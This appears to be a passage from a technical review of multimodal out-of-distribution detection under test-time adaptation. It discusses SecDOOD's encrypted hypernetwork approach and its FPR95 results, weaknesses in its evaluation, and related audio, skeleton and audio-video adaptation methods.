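3. The server feeds the encrypted features to the hypernetwork, which produces weights for a classifier. The encryption allows this calculation without revealing the features.
4. The device decrypts the weights and classifies the clips.

The classifier's weights depend on the features the device has just sent, so an unknown clip can influence the weights used to classify it. The procedure as described keeps no memory of earlier clips, so any resulting error doesn't carry over to later ones, whereas with AEO it could.

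The tests use the MultiOOD datasets. The table's last column gives the lowest FPR95 that any standard score reached with ordinary training. All values are percentages.

| Test | SecDOOD FPR95 | Best standard score |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD, HMDB51 | 37.0 | 36.8 (ViM) |
| Near-OOD, UCF101 | 7.5 | 12.1 (Mahalanobis) |
| Near-OOD, Kinetics-600 | 62.4 | 64.1 (softmax) |
| Near-OOD, EPIC-Kitchens | 62.7 | 75.9 (GEN) |
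| Far-OOD, HMDB51 known | 22.2 | 16.7 (ViM) |
| Far-OOD, Kinetics-600 known | 57.1 | 54.9 (GEN) |

SecDOOD does well on new actions from the same dataset. Its near-OOD results are within two points of those of Dynamic Prototype Updating with the energy score on all four datasets, although the paper doesn't make that comparison. On far-OOD data, a standard score has a lower average FPR95 than SecDOOD in both tests. With HMDB51 as the known data, SecDOOD's average AUROC is 93.8%. The paper lists an average of 93.9% for ViM, but this is probably a misprint, because ViM's four results average 95.9%.

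These tests don't change the recording conditions of the known classes, so they can't show that the generated weights adapt to a particular device or room, which is the purpose of the method. The gains may come from how the hypernetwork is trained, or from keeping only a selected half of the channels. On UCF101, FPR95 was 11.6% with all the channels, 12.6% with a random half and 7.5% with the selected half.

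Li and colleagues report that SecDOOD needs a third of the computation that training on the device does. An operator could instead train an ordinary classifier on the server and copy it to the device once. SecDOOD needs 16% more computation than running a fixed network on the device, mostly for encryption. The only baselines not trained on the device are randomly initialised networks, so it is unclear whether SecDOOD's generated weights improve on a properly trained fixed classifier.

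It also needs a reliable connection to download about 4.8 MB in the HMDB51 near-OOD test, or 42.8 MB in the far-OOD test with Kinetics-600 as the known data. At 5 MB per second, the downloads take about 1 second and 8.6 seconds, which could be too slow for a system that must react to an unknown event immediately.

### Sound alone and skeletons

No published method for sound alone or for skeletons appears to adapt to unlabelled inputs while also rejecting unknown classes. *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise* (2025) covers changed conditions but not unknown classes. *Towards Open World Sound Event Detection* (2026) covers unknown sounds, but a person reviews the sounds the system flags and supplies labelled examples before the system learns the new classes. This takes human work but avoids the risk of the system learning from its own mistakes.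 For skeletons, the method by Zhu and colleagues adapts without labels but assigns every sequence to a known class.

Work that combines sound and video often has the same restriction. *Exploring Audio Cues for Enhanced Test-Time Video Model Adaptation* (2025) uses a pretrained audio model to identify the sounds in a clip, and a language model to map those sounds to one of the known video labels. The video network then adapts towards that label. The sound of splashing could correct a wrong label if swimming is a known class. If it isn't, the method would still have to choose a known label, and could make the network more confident in that wrong label.

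*Decoupling Stability and Plasticity for Multi-Modal Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses "out-of-distribution" to describe known classes under changed conditions. Better results on its "OOD" clips therefore mean better classification of known actions and sounds, not better rejection of unknown ones.
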